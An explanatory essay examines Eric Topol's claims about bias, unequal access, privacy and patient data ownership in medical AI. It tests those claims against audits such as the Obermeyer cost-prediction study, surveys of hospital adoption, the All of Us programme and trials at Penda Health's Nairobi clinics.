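# Eric Topol on bias, equity, privacy and data ownership in medical AI

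## What Topol has said about bias and unequal benefit

Eric Topol is an American cardiologist who has written about digital medicine for doctors and general readers since the early 2010s. He expects artificial intelligence to make diagnosis more accurate and give doctors more time with their patients. Since at least 2019 he has also warned that it could serve some patients much worse than others, either because its data leave people out or because only the well-off get to use it. He also worries about privacy, and his favoured remedy is for patients to own their medical data.

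Topol is executive vice president of Scripps Research, a large non-profit biomedical institute, and founded and directs its Translational Institute, according to Cameron's interview *Eric Topol* (2026) in Scientific American. Before that he founded a medical school at the Cleveland Clinic. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in its profile *Eric J. Topol*, credits him with more than 1,300 peer-reviewed articles. His four popular books are *The Creative Destruction of Medicine* (2012), *The Patient Will See You Now* (2014), *Deep Medicine* (2019) and *Super Agers* (2025). The British government commissioned him to lead the Topol Review, a 2019 report on how the National Health Service should prepare its staff for genomics, digital tools and AI. He also leads part of All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research programme. He told the medical publisher EMJ (2026) that it set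 out to enrol a much broader cross-section of people than earlier projects had. He therefore has a stake in one of the remedies he recommends, which is collecting more representative data.

### Training data, labels and health inequity

Suppose a company wants a model that rates how bad arthritis is from a knee X-ray. The company collects many old X-rays and pairs each one with an answer, called its label. These pairs are the training data. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the model's internal settings so that its outputs come closer to the labels. The model then applies the patterns it has learned to new knee X-rays.

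Training data are unrepresentative if some groups of patients are missing from the old X-rays, or rarer there than among the patients the model will serve. This is easy to overlook because a low overall error rate can hide it. If 95 of every 100 X-rays come from group A and 5 from group B, and the model misjudges 5% of A's knees and 30% of B's, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or 6.25%. Training pushes the model to lower that overall rate, and about three-quarters of it comes from group A, even though the model is six times as likely to misjudge a knee from group B. More X-rays from group B would help.

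More X-rays of group B's knees would not fix label bias, in which the label itself is at fault. For example, if the label is a doctor's grade and the grading scale leaves out some causes of pain that are more common in group B, the model learns to leave them out too.

A health inequity is an avoidable and unfair difference in health or care between groups. A biased model creates one when people act on its output, for example when a surgeon turns away a patient whose knee the model has rated as mild. An accurate model can create one too. If doctors miss 10% of treatable knees in both group A and group B, and the model halves that figure only in the clinics that group A attends, a gap of five percentage points opens between the groups. Group B is no worse off than before, but better training data would not close the gap.

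### The warnings of 2019

Topol warned about both unequal use and biased data in *High-performance medicine*, a long review of medical AI published in Nature Medicine in January 2019. He wrote that if the "haves" take up AI more than everyone else, already wide gaps in health outcomes could widen further. Separately, he wrote that datasets that lack minorities build bias into the algorithms trained on them.

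Topol's examples, melanoma and genomics, both concern who is represented in the data. Melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer, and a model trained on photographs of pale skin has had little chance to learn how it looks on dark skin. Genetic research has drawn mainly on people of European descent. A genetic risk score adds up the small effects of many variants, and effects estimated in one population may not hold in another. It is reasonable to expect worse performance in the patients left out, but measuring how much worse requires test results broken down by group.

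Topol also conceded in the review that human bias may be worse than algorithmic bias. The comparison is fair, because if doctors already under-treat a group, a model with a milder version of the same fault would be an improvement. But models often learn from labels that doctors supplied, so they can pick up the doctors' bias. A faulty model can also harm more people than a prejudiced doctor, who sees only their own patients, because a hospital chain can install the model everywhere at once. In 2026, Topol made a similar comparison about mistakes in general, telling EMJ that "human errors occur at a much higher rate" than AI's. That may well be true on average, but AI could still make more errors than doctors do for some groups of patients.

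*Deep Medicine* came out in March 2019, but Topol says he had written it at least a year earlier, so the book and the review reflect much the same stage of his thinking. One chapter, "Deep Liabilities", covers what could go wrong. Health Populi's review of the book, *Can AI Make Healthcare Human Again?* (2019), reports that Topol sees bias as "baked into the system" because the patients who enrol in clinical trials seldom resemble the population at large. On that account, the bias begins with trial recruitment, well before anyone trains a model, and an algorithm inherits it by learning from trial data or from the medical practice that grew out of the trials.

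According to Health Populi's review, the same chapter returns to the gap between haves and have-nots and describes how AI's biases often harm the most vulnerable. The reviewer also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote in *Homo Deus* that medicine aimed to heal the sick in the last century but increasingly aims to upgrade the healthy in this one. Harari's worry is about access. Enhancement technology can go first to those who can pay even if the data behind it are unbiased.

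In AJMC's *Restoring the Doctor–Patient Relationship With Artificial Intelligence*, Topol listed unresolved privacy problems in the United States (he thought Europe had done better), human bias that corrupts the inputs, and the existing inequities of American health care and society. He said AI could make things worse if nobody dealt with these problems, but he did not offer them as a reason to hold back. He insisted that the status quo had to change because the United States spends more on health than any other country and still has poor outcomes.

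### AI as a remedy

Two years later, Topol made the opposite case, that AI could help correct inequities. He and Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued this in "Artificial intelligence, bias, and patients' perspectives", a short opinion piece published in The Lancet in May 2021. Their main example was a study of knees that Obermeyer had co-written.

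The researchers trained their model to predict how much pain patients reported, rather than training it on radiologists' readings, as is usual. As Pearson recounts in *Want less bias in medical AI?*, the model's score explained more of the pain in all patients than standard measures of severity did, and it was especially useful for Black patients and for patients with low income or little education. Using the model's score instead of the radiologist's doubled the proportion of Black patients' knees that qualified for replacement surgery.

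In a passage that econsalut's *Patients and AI* (2021) reprints, Obermeyer and Topol recommend training algorithms on labels tied to clinical outcomes "rather than doctors' judgments". They hope this will lead to a better understanding of what causes pain. The model's only input is the X-ray, so if it can predict pain that the radiologist's grade doesn't explain, the image must contain something associated with that pain that the grade misses. But that feature may not cause the pain. It could be more common in a group that has more pain for other reasons, such as heavier work or poorer treatment. Surgery on the knee would then help less than the score implies.

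The study also combined two remedies. It used a new label, and the people who supplied the pain scores were racially and ethnically diverse. Pearson reports that Obermeyer and Topol attributed the model's success over radiologists largely to its training on these people's own scores. The case therefore supports representative data as much as better labels. It also concerns only eligibility on paper. A patient who newly qualifies for a knee replacement still needs a referral, insurance and time off work.

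Topol's next large survey of the field, *AI in health and medicine* (2022), was more guarded. The paper, which he wrote as senior author with Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues, reviewed two years of progress and listed racial bias and a shortage of data among the serious challenges developers had yet to meet.

### What changed by 2026

In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, an essay for the journal Dædalus, Topol (2026) recalls having argued that AI can reduce health inequities, but adds that without deliberate efforts to put fairness first, AI systems "are likely to exacerbate them". He gives no reference for the earlier argument, but the Lancet piece fits the description. In 2019 he had written that greater use by the haves could widen gaps. He now treats wider gaps as probable unless somebody works to prevent them.

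He said much the same to EMJ in January 2026, when he told the publication that making AI promote equity takes deliberate work and "doesn't happen by accident". He mentioned scan-reading projects in Africa, India and South America and a British mental health chatbot, and said the projects that succeeded were the ones "built with that purpose from the outset". He added that the people who most need such help typically cannot get it.

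This claim is hard to test. If a project counts as deliberate because it narrowed a gap, the claim can never fail. A few successes that all had an equitable purpose don't show that the purpose made the difference, since many well-intentioned projects may have failed. A proper test would need tools whose makers gave no special thought to equity, and a record of how the gap between groups changed after hospitals adopted them. It would also need equity-minded projects that failed.

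The equity passage fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the essay. Topol gives bias and fairness two sentences near the end, after several pages on what AI could achieve. His largest hope is that AI will help prevent disease by combining a person's "full stack" of data (health records, laboratory results, scans, genome, blood proteins, environmental exposures and readings from wearable sensors) to forecast cancer, heart disease or dementia years ahead. But a patient with no regular doctor, smartwatch or sequenced genome would have very little of this data, and Topol does not discuss who would pay to collect it.

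Topol also does not repeat his 2019 warning about genomics where it would matter most, in his praise of Delphi-2M, a model that forecasts a person's diseases over the next twenty years. Its makers built and validated it on the records of 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research collection, and of nearly two million people in Denmark. He notes that its predictions improved when the researchers added polygenic risk scores, the sums of small genetic effects described above, but does not say whether they improved equally for people of different ancestry. He almost certainly knows about this issue, given his role in All of Us. The omission seems to reflect a common habit of discussing benefits and risks separately.

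In these texts, Topol does not compare wealthy teaching hospitals with safety-net providers, the hospitals and clinics that mainly treat poor or uninsured patients. In the 2019 review he wrote about richer and poorer people. In 2026 he extended the point to countries, mostly with optimism. His Dædalus essay says the clinical benefits are "not limited to high-income countries", citing a trial in Nairobi clinics, and he told EMJ that the people who need AI most lack access in every country, including rich ones. He comes closest to comparing institutions in the essay, where he complains that payment rules have not kept up with medical AI and that misaligned incentives delay its adoption. Such delays would presumably last longest where money is scarcest, though Topol does not say so.

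### The claims to test

Topol tends to discuss bias, access and privacy together, but each requires different evidence. He claims that models make more errors, or more harmful ones, in patients who are poorly represented in the training data. Audits can check this by comparing a model's performance across groups. They can also show whether missing patients or a badly chosen label caused the problem, which matters because the remedies differ. His claim about unequal access would hold even if every model were flawless. Testing it requires evidence on which hospitals and patients use AI, and on whether those who start with the least gain as much as the rest.

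In the essay, Topol admits that medicine has a poor record on privacy and security, and suggests that things could improve if individuals owned their medical data and kept it on a secure platform. He does not say there whether ownership would make datasets more representative, and it could make them more or less representative. People who distrust hospitals might contribute more data if they controlled it, or they might withhold it. Lawyers and engineers are better placed than cardiologists like Topol to say whether the law could give patients that kind of ownership, and what it would add to their existing rights.

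## Audits of datasets and algorithms: which patients the errors fall on

Audits compare a model's error rates across groups of patients. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 sick patients belong to group A and 100 to group B. A model detects 90% of the cases in A (810) and 60% of those in B (60), for an overall rate of 87%. A hospital that saw only the overall rate might well buy the model. But the model misses 10% of A's cases and 40% of B's, so it is four times as likely to miss a sick patient from group B. Group B makes up 10% of the sick patients but about 31% of the missed ones (40 of 130).

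This calculation requires knowing which group each patient belongs to, and developers often lack that information. The trade publication HealthITAnalytics describes an analysis of 23 competitions to build medical imaging models. Demographic information such as race, age or sex was missing from 61% of the data, and none of the competitions checked for bias against underrepresented groups.

### Where the training data came from

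Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, took an indirect approach by examining where the patients in training data came from. They searched a large database of biomedical papers for studies published from 2015 to 2019 that trained image-reading algorithms on American patients. Of the 74 studies they found, 56 used at least one group of patients traceable to a particular state. Californian patients appeared in 22 of the 56, patients from Massachusetts in 15, New Yorkers in 14 and Pennsylvanians in 5. Thirty-four states, including Florida, Illinois and most of the South, did not appear. Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the brief, adds that about 60% of the traceable studies relied on California, Massachusetts and New York alone.

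The remaining 18 studies used only multi-state groups, which may have included some patients from the 34 "missing" states. A state is also a rough stand-in for what matters medically. A hospital in Los Angeles may well see a wider mix of patients than one in a missing state. Kaushal and colleagues argue that geography still matters because diet, exposure to chemicals and much else vary with it. That is a good reason to test a model in Mississippi before using it there, but we can't tell from it how many more errors the model would make.

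Datasets are also unevenly distributed across countries. Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk* describes a review of 7,314 AI studies, in which 40.8% of the datasets came from the United States and 13.7% from China.

The evidence is more direct for chest X-rays. In *Health Care AI Systems Are Biased*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz noted that algorithms do worse at reading the X-rays of whichever gender is underrepresented in their training data. On skin cancer in darker skin, Topol's example in 2019, they could report only that researchers were concerned. They also warned that diverse data would not guarantee an unbiased model, and an audit from the year before had shown why.

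### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Science, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial product that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year. Outside researchers rarely see how such products work, but this team had the product's inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict, and its scores. They also had the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

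The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. It predicted the cost of the patient's care in the coming year, which the hospital treated as a measure of need. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of predicted costs for the programme, and primary care doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

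The algorithm predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups. Among patients with the median score, later care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The bias appeared when the researchers compared how ill the patients were. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often people see a doctor, the team also checked laboratory results and blood pressure. At any given score, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia.

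The explanation was that hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poor transport, difficulty getting time off work, distrust of hospitals and discrimination by doctors. A model that accurately predicts cost will therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. This is called label bias, and removing race from the inputs did not prevent it.

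To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is probably higher than any real model could reach, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses during the year, which a hospital can only predict. When the team trained new models on the hospital's own records, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for the model trained to predict total cost and 26.7% for the one trained to predict active chronic conditions. The illness model was less suited to a hospital that mainly wants to save money, because the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those the cost model ranked highest.

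More diverse data would not have solved the problem. Black patients already made up about 12% of the sample, and adding more of them to the original training data would only have helped the model predict more precisely how little was spent on them. The manufacturer found the same bias when it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the same patients and inputs but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

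"Algorithms are not biased," Topol told TIME seven months before this study appeared, but the data that people choose for them often are. The interview was published on 14 March 2019 as Park's *Cardiologist Eric Topol on How AI Can Bring Humanity Back to Medicine* (2019). The spending records in the study were accurate, and the mistake was to use them as a measure of need. Anyone guided by Topol's remark might have looked for missing patients instead. The remark is defensible if the label counts as part of the data, and Obermeyer and colleagues use similar language when they write that developers must change the data they feed the algorithm, "specifically, the labels". By 2021, when he and Obermeyer recommended better labels in The Lancet, Topol had a more complete account of the problem.

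In the same interview, Topol said that AI would always need "human backup", but doctors' review made little difference here. Doctors saw extra information about the patients and could decide whom to enrol, yet 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. A better label made far more difference, and hospitals may be able to find one without a huge study. For example, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a tool that can identify the least biased of several labels from the records of about a thousand patients.

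### Identical cases, different patients

Large language models need a different kind of audit because they are trained on too much text for anyone to count the patients in it. Researchers can instead write a medical case, change only the description of the patient, and see whether the model's advice changes.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had one version with no social description and 23 that gave details such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation. For every version, the models answered four multiple-choice questions about how urgent the case was, what tests the patient needed, whether to admit them and whether to assess their mental health.

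The largest differences were in the mental health answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was homeless. Differences in urgency were around 3% and were significant in only two of the nine models. One model's score for further testing was 7.4% higher for high-income patients.

Nature Medicine published a larger version of the study in April 2025, with 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million responses. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. They also recommended advanced scans significantly more often for high-income patients. UCSF CODEX, a university group that works on diagnosis, reports in its summary, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, that changing the instructions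 to GPT-4o reduced the bias in 67% of cases.

Some of these differences are harder to judge than others. Homelessness can be relevant to a patient's mental health, and it can be a reason to admit someone who has nowhere safe to recover. But a patient's income is no reason to order a scan, and it is hard to see why being gay should lead to a psychiatric assessment of someone with chest pain. UCSF CODEX notes that the differences did not match what real doctors would recommend.

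The test also cannot show why a model gives different advice. The reason may be that medical and popular writing contains too little about some groups, or plenty that is prejudiced or out of date. *Same child, different risk* (2026), a study of how language models explain childhood obesity, cites earlier research in which four major commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race. Those models had evidently learned from writing about race, so missing data cannot be the only cause, and more text of the same sort would presumably make things worse.

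The changed recommendations also do not amount to harm, because nobody was ill and no doctor acted on the advice. In practice, a doctor might ignore an unnecessary referral, or might not notice that a poorer patient had been offered fewer tests. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where several of the researchers work, said the team's next steps included trying models in hospitals to measure their real-world effects.

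The models in the 2024 tests are now old, and the percentages should not be applied to current ones. Omar and colleagues found that larger models were no less biased than smaller ones, which is some reason to doubt that greater capability alone removes the problem. But this is weak evidence about models two years newer, which may also have been trained differently. Other teams have found that the pattern depends on the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), an audit of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested less need for pain medication in women, while Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of the teaching cases it wrote. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (2026), by Tessler, Omar and colleagues, used 100 invented emergency cases and varied the clinical detail as well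 as the patient. Varying the detail is useful because a model may rely more on stereotypes when it has little other information about someone.

### When AI narrows a gap

The knee study that Topol and Obermeyer praised in The Lancet is the best evidence on the other side. Black patients often report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays have the same grade. According to Stanford HAI, this led some researchers to wonder whether the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

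The team's model predicted pain from X-rays alone, so it could help settle the question. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the model was trained on 2,877 people and validated on another 1,295, all aged 45 to 79 and with knee arthritis or a high risk of it. When the researchers compared patients whose knees were rated equally bad, the racial gap in pain shrank by 9% using the radiologists' grades and by 43% using the model's scores. Over half of the gap remained even with the model's scores, so the X-rays didn't explain everything, but the standard grades had clearly left out a good deal.

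The same team ran probably the cleanest test of Topol's claim about missing patients. They removed all the Black patients from the training data and trained the model again. Because a smaller dataset usually makes a model worse no matter who is missing, they also trained models on five datasets of the same reduced size, made by randomly removing patients who were not Black. They repeated the test for patients with low incomes and for those with less education. In every comparison, the models whose training data included the group in question predicted pain better and explained more of the gaps between groups. The label and the amount of data were the same each time, so the difference must have come from who was included.

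Topol is therefore right that leaving people out of the training data can make a model worse for them. But the result covers one joint and one label, and the size of the effect will vary. If a group's disease looks the same on a scan as everyone else's, leaving that group out may reduce the model's accuracy for them very little.

### All of Us as a remedy

The obvious remedy for missing patients is to recruit them. The largest American attempt is All of Us, a National Institutes of Health programme that Topol helps to lead. It has enrolled more than 888,000 people, according to the All of Us Research Program's *Funding and Research Partnerships*. Researchers can use data from about 747,000 of them, including more than 535,000 whole genomes and nearly 482,000 health records. NIH (2026) describes this as the world's largest database combining genomes and health records.

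NIH also says that 86% of participants come from groups that medical research has historically underrepresented. The figure is high partly because those groups include women, older adults and people who live outside cities. Tang, Samarakoon and colleagues report in *2025Q4R6 v9 Data Characterization Report* that about 56% of participants are White and 63% are female. About 23% have an advanced degree, a much higher share than among all American adults. Tang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent the US population.

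A dataset can still be useful without mirroring the population. A rare group may need to be overrepresented for a model to learn about it. Black participants make up 16.5% of those with whole genomes, or roughly 88,000 people, which should help considerably with the genetic risk scores that Topol worried about in 2019. Asian participants make up only 3.4%, about half their share of the US population.

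The programme can do much less for his other example, melanoma. Tang and colleagues list surveys, health records, physical measurements, Fitbit readings and genetic data among its data types, but no X-rays or photographs of skin. Denny (2026), in *Advancing Cross-NIH Science Through Shared Genomic and Real-World Data Infrastructure*, mentions a separate study of retinal images with 5,000 participants. Most of the algorithms in the Stanford survey, which read images, would need data from elsewhere.

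Many participants' data are also incomplete. Over a third have no health record in the release, and the records that exist may omit some care. Fewer than 10% have Fitbit data, even though the programme gave free devices to people from underrepresented groups. Only about 43,000 people, or 6%, have supplied survey answers, physical measurements, health records, Fitbit readings and genetic data, and even this is less than the "full stack" Topol hopes to use to forecast disease. Everyone in the database chose to join, and the rules on consent affect who does. A health record shows the care a person received, so a developer who trained a model on these records to predict spending could reproduce the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

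A lack of money is now the main obstacle to recruiting more people to the All of Us Research Program. Denny, who runs the programme, told an NIH council in May 2026 that the goal was to have a million participants with a full set of baseline data by the end of the year. But the programme expects $122 million in appropriations for the 2027 financial year, nearly 80% less than in 2023. It says the cuts have already reduced enrolment and data collection and delayed its plans to recruit children. Enrolment stood at 883,000 at the end of June and has since grown by only about 5,000, so the programme will almost certainly miss its target by more than 100,000 people.

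## Trials and adoption studies: who gets the benefit

Suppose a company sells a model that spots sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, equally early in every group of patients. The model uses vital signs and blood tests, so a hospital needs electronic records that supply them as they come in. The hospital must also pay for the software, test it on local patients, retest it after each update, and have enough nurses to respond to its alerts. Only hospitals that can do all this will catch more sepsis, so even an unbiased model can widen the gap between their patients and those at other hospitals.

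Money is one obstacle to adoption. *Rural Hospitals and the AI Advantage* (American Hospital Association, 2026) reports that nearly half of rural hospitals in the United States operate at a loss, but suggests that tight budgets may also push them towards more practical uses of AI. Tools that patients use at home also require a device, an internet connection and often good English. In the opinion piece *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, Amirfar (2026), an administrator at a safety-net hospital in Brooklyn, cites a study which found that Black patients, patients who did not speak English and those from poorer areas were less likely to complete video and telephone appointments during the Covid-19 pandemic.

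### Which hospitals use AI, and which check it

A national study by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in Health Affairs in 2025, found that about 65% of American hospitals used predictive AI, the University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports. These models estimate things like a patient's risk of deteriorating or missing an appointment. Only 61% of the hospitals using them had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that such checks were more common at hospitals that had high profit margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger health system. Nong told the University of Minnesota that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients.

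*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a 2025 US government report by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, gives newer figures from a survey of about 2,000 hospitals. The share using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The report also puts Nong's 44% in context. In 2023, 44% of hospitals with predictive AI checked all or most of their models for bias and another 29% checked some or a few, so most did at least some checking. By 2024, 57% checked all or most.

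Nearly all of that improvement came from hospitals in larger systems:

| | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | In a system, 2023 | In a system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI | 31% | 37% | 81% | 86% |
| Of users, check all or most models for accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| Of users, check all or most models for bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |

The gap between system and independent hospitals in using predictive AI barely changed, but the gap in checking it for bias nearly doubled, from 16 percentage points to 31. Multiplying the 2024 rates of use and checking suggests that about 53% of system hospitals use predictive AI and check most of it for bias, compared with 11% of independent ones. The figures for checking at independent hospitals are rough because they come from staff reports at fewer than 200 hospitals. Independent hospitals are not always poor, but the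 survey shows the same pattern by location, with 81% of urban hospitals and 56% of rural ones using predictive AI in 2024.

Whether a hospital uses AI depends a lot on which electronic record system it bought years ago. In 2024, 90% of hospitals with the market-leading system used predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest, and most hospitals using it got at least some of their models from their record vendor. Generative AI, which writes text, seems to be following the same pattern. In a 2024 survey reported in JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, 31.5% of hospitals already used it within their records. Hospitals with predictive AI were 26 percentage points more likely to have generative AI or to plan to have it within a year.

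*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) looked at software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, which Topol hopes will give doctors more time with patients. Among hospitals that used electronic health records from Epic, the largest vendor, 62.6% had adopted it by June 2025. After adjustment for other differences between hospitals, adoption was 67.6% among those with the best operating margins and 58.0% among those with the worst. But it was higher at hospitals with "disproportionate share" status, which treat many low-income patients, than at other hospitals (64.3% compared with 57.8%).

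So treating poor patients does not by itself keep a hospital from adopting AI. But the study left out the 58% of hospitals that did not use Epic, where money and old software may be bigger obstacles. It also counted a hospital as an adopter if any part of its health system had adopted the software, so some hospitals counted as adopters may not have had it yet.

The newest figures give little information about who is being left behind. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a market research firm's survey in which 75% of health systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. The firm surveyed executives at only 120 systems. Because independent hospitals don't belong to systems, the survey presumably missed most of those that were furthest behind in 2024.

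None of these surveys measured whether patients were better off. In Chang and colleagues' report, billing was the fastest-growing use, rising from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI in a year. A hospital without billing software may lose money, but its patients don't directly miss out on better care. Hospitals that lag behind may avoid harm if the models they would have bought are poor and they have nobody to check them. The adoption figures support Topol's warning about haves and have-nots in access to the technology, but they don't show that a gap in health has followed.

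### Amirfar's argument from a safety-net hospital

In NEJM AI, Amirfar writes that he suspects patients like those at his hospital will be among the last to benefit from AI, because they were among the last to benefit from electronic records and telemedicine. He argues from experience and history and offers no new measurements. Small hospitals trailed large ones by more than 34 percentage points in adopting comprehensive electronic records. Even after the federal government spent billions on incentives, safety-net hospitals often had basic records but lacked advanced functions.

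Amirfar also describes how AI could leave poor patients worse off in absolute terms, which Topol's warning about unequal use does not cover. In a 2025 survey by American insurance regulators, 71% of insurers said they used AI to help manage which care they would pay for. If insurers use AI to refuse more claims, a rich hospital could buy software to contest the refusals, while a safety-net hospital might have to absorb the losses. This is plausible, but the survey figure does not show how often insurers wrongly refuse claims or which hospitals suffer most.

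The comparison with electronic records is the strongest part of Amirfar's case, since hospitals often get predictive AI through their record systems. It may be too pessimistic about cost, because a hospital with a suitable record system can add a language model for much less than it paid for the system. Amirfar wants the federal government to pay 90% of the cost of AI at hospitals in remote areas, and vendors to charge less to hospitals that mainly serve patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. He also proposes local support centres like the 62 that helped hospitals and clinics adopt electronic records.

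### The Nairobi clinics

Topol's main example of AI helping patients outside rich countries is a study at Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool called AI Consult in nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. As an officer filled in the patient's record, AI Consult sent the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned a green, yellow or red signal. The officer had to open and acknowledge a red warning but could then ignore the advice.

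Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and 108 doctors reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They made treatment errors in roughly 49% of visits, compared with roughly 57% for clinicians without it, or one fewer error for every 14 visits. But the reviewers saw only the written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

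It is unclear whether the AI helped patients recover. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study and employed several of its authors, and most of the other authors worked for Penda.

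Topol calls this "a randomized trial" in his Dædalus essay. Penda did randomly assign half of the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool, but the paper describes the work as a quality improvement study. Topol correctly reports the fall in errors but leaves out the result for patients, which matters more for a claim about clinical benefits.

That omission matters more now that a formal trial has tested nearly the same tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, appeared in Nature Medicine in the summer of 2026, after Topol's essay. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But the two groups drew quite different numbers of patients from each clinic, and after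 adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

Expert reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool, and the odds that reviewers judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher for those clinicians. Better decisions may take longer than two weeks to improve patients' health, or may matter only in unusual cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. Cases like this are too rare to change an overall failure rate of 2% much, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events.

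The Gates Foundation funded this trial and the non-profit PATH sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Penda employees were again among the authors, but the trial did not depend on OpenAI's money. Its disappointing main result is therefore a better guide than the earlier study to the tool's short-term effect on patients.

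Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by more than that. This is good evidence that the price of AI itself need not exclude poor patients. But Penda had used cloud-based records since 2017 and already had staff who audited its care, advantages that many clinics lack. Iyer notes in *How AI can help bridge healthcare gaps worldwide* that Africa has more than 18% of the world's people but 1.3% of its data storage, and that many Africans lack reliable mobile internet. Horizon1000, a project by OpenAI and the Gates Foundation that Iyer also describes, could provide a harder test by bringing AI to 1,000 African clinics.

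Testing Topol's claim about inequities requires measuring both richer and poorer patients. Neither study measured a richer group alongside Penda's patients, so even a clear improvement at Penda would not have shown that AI narrowed the gap. In an invented example, suppose treatment errors at Penda fall from 57% of visits to 49%, while a wealthy hospital buys a better system and cuts its errors from 30% to 20%. Penda's patients are better off, but the gap has grown from 27 percentage points to 29.

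### A chatbot for people seeking therapy

The British mental health chatbot that Topol praised to EMJ comes closer to passing this test. He did not name it, but his description fits Limbic Access, which Habicht and colleagues studied in Nature Medicine in 2024. People in England can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, a free service for anxiety and depression, often by filling in an online form. The chatbot does not provide therapy, but replaces the form with a conversation that collects the same details and asks about symptoms.

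As The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* explains, the researchers compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 that kept an ordinary online form. They chose services with similar numbers of referrals, recovery rates and waiting times, and compared the three months before the launch with the three months after it. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 with the chatbot and from 30,425 to 32,240 without it. The published increases are 15% and 6%, although the chatbot services' totals give 17.5%. Dividing their increase by the later total instead of the earlier one gives 15%.

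The increases were largest among minorities. Referrals of Black and Black British people rose by 40% with the chatbot and 4% without it, and those of Asian and Asian British people rose by 39% and 8%. Referrals of both groups grew much faster than total referrals at the chatbot services, so their share of the total must have risen by about a fifth. Referrals of nonbinary people rose by 179%, compared with a 5% fall at the other services, but this group is probably so small that a modest number of extra people could produce a large percentage increase.

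The chatbot study is the best evidence among Topol's examples that AI can narrow a gap, because the researchers measured the groups together and had a comparison. It is weaker than a randomised trial, since the services that adopted the chatbot may have differed in other ways, such as their outreach effort. Both the chatbot and the form required internet access, so the study provides little evidence about people who are not online.

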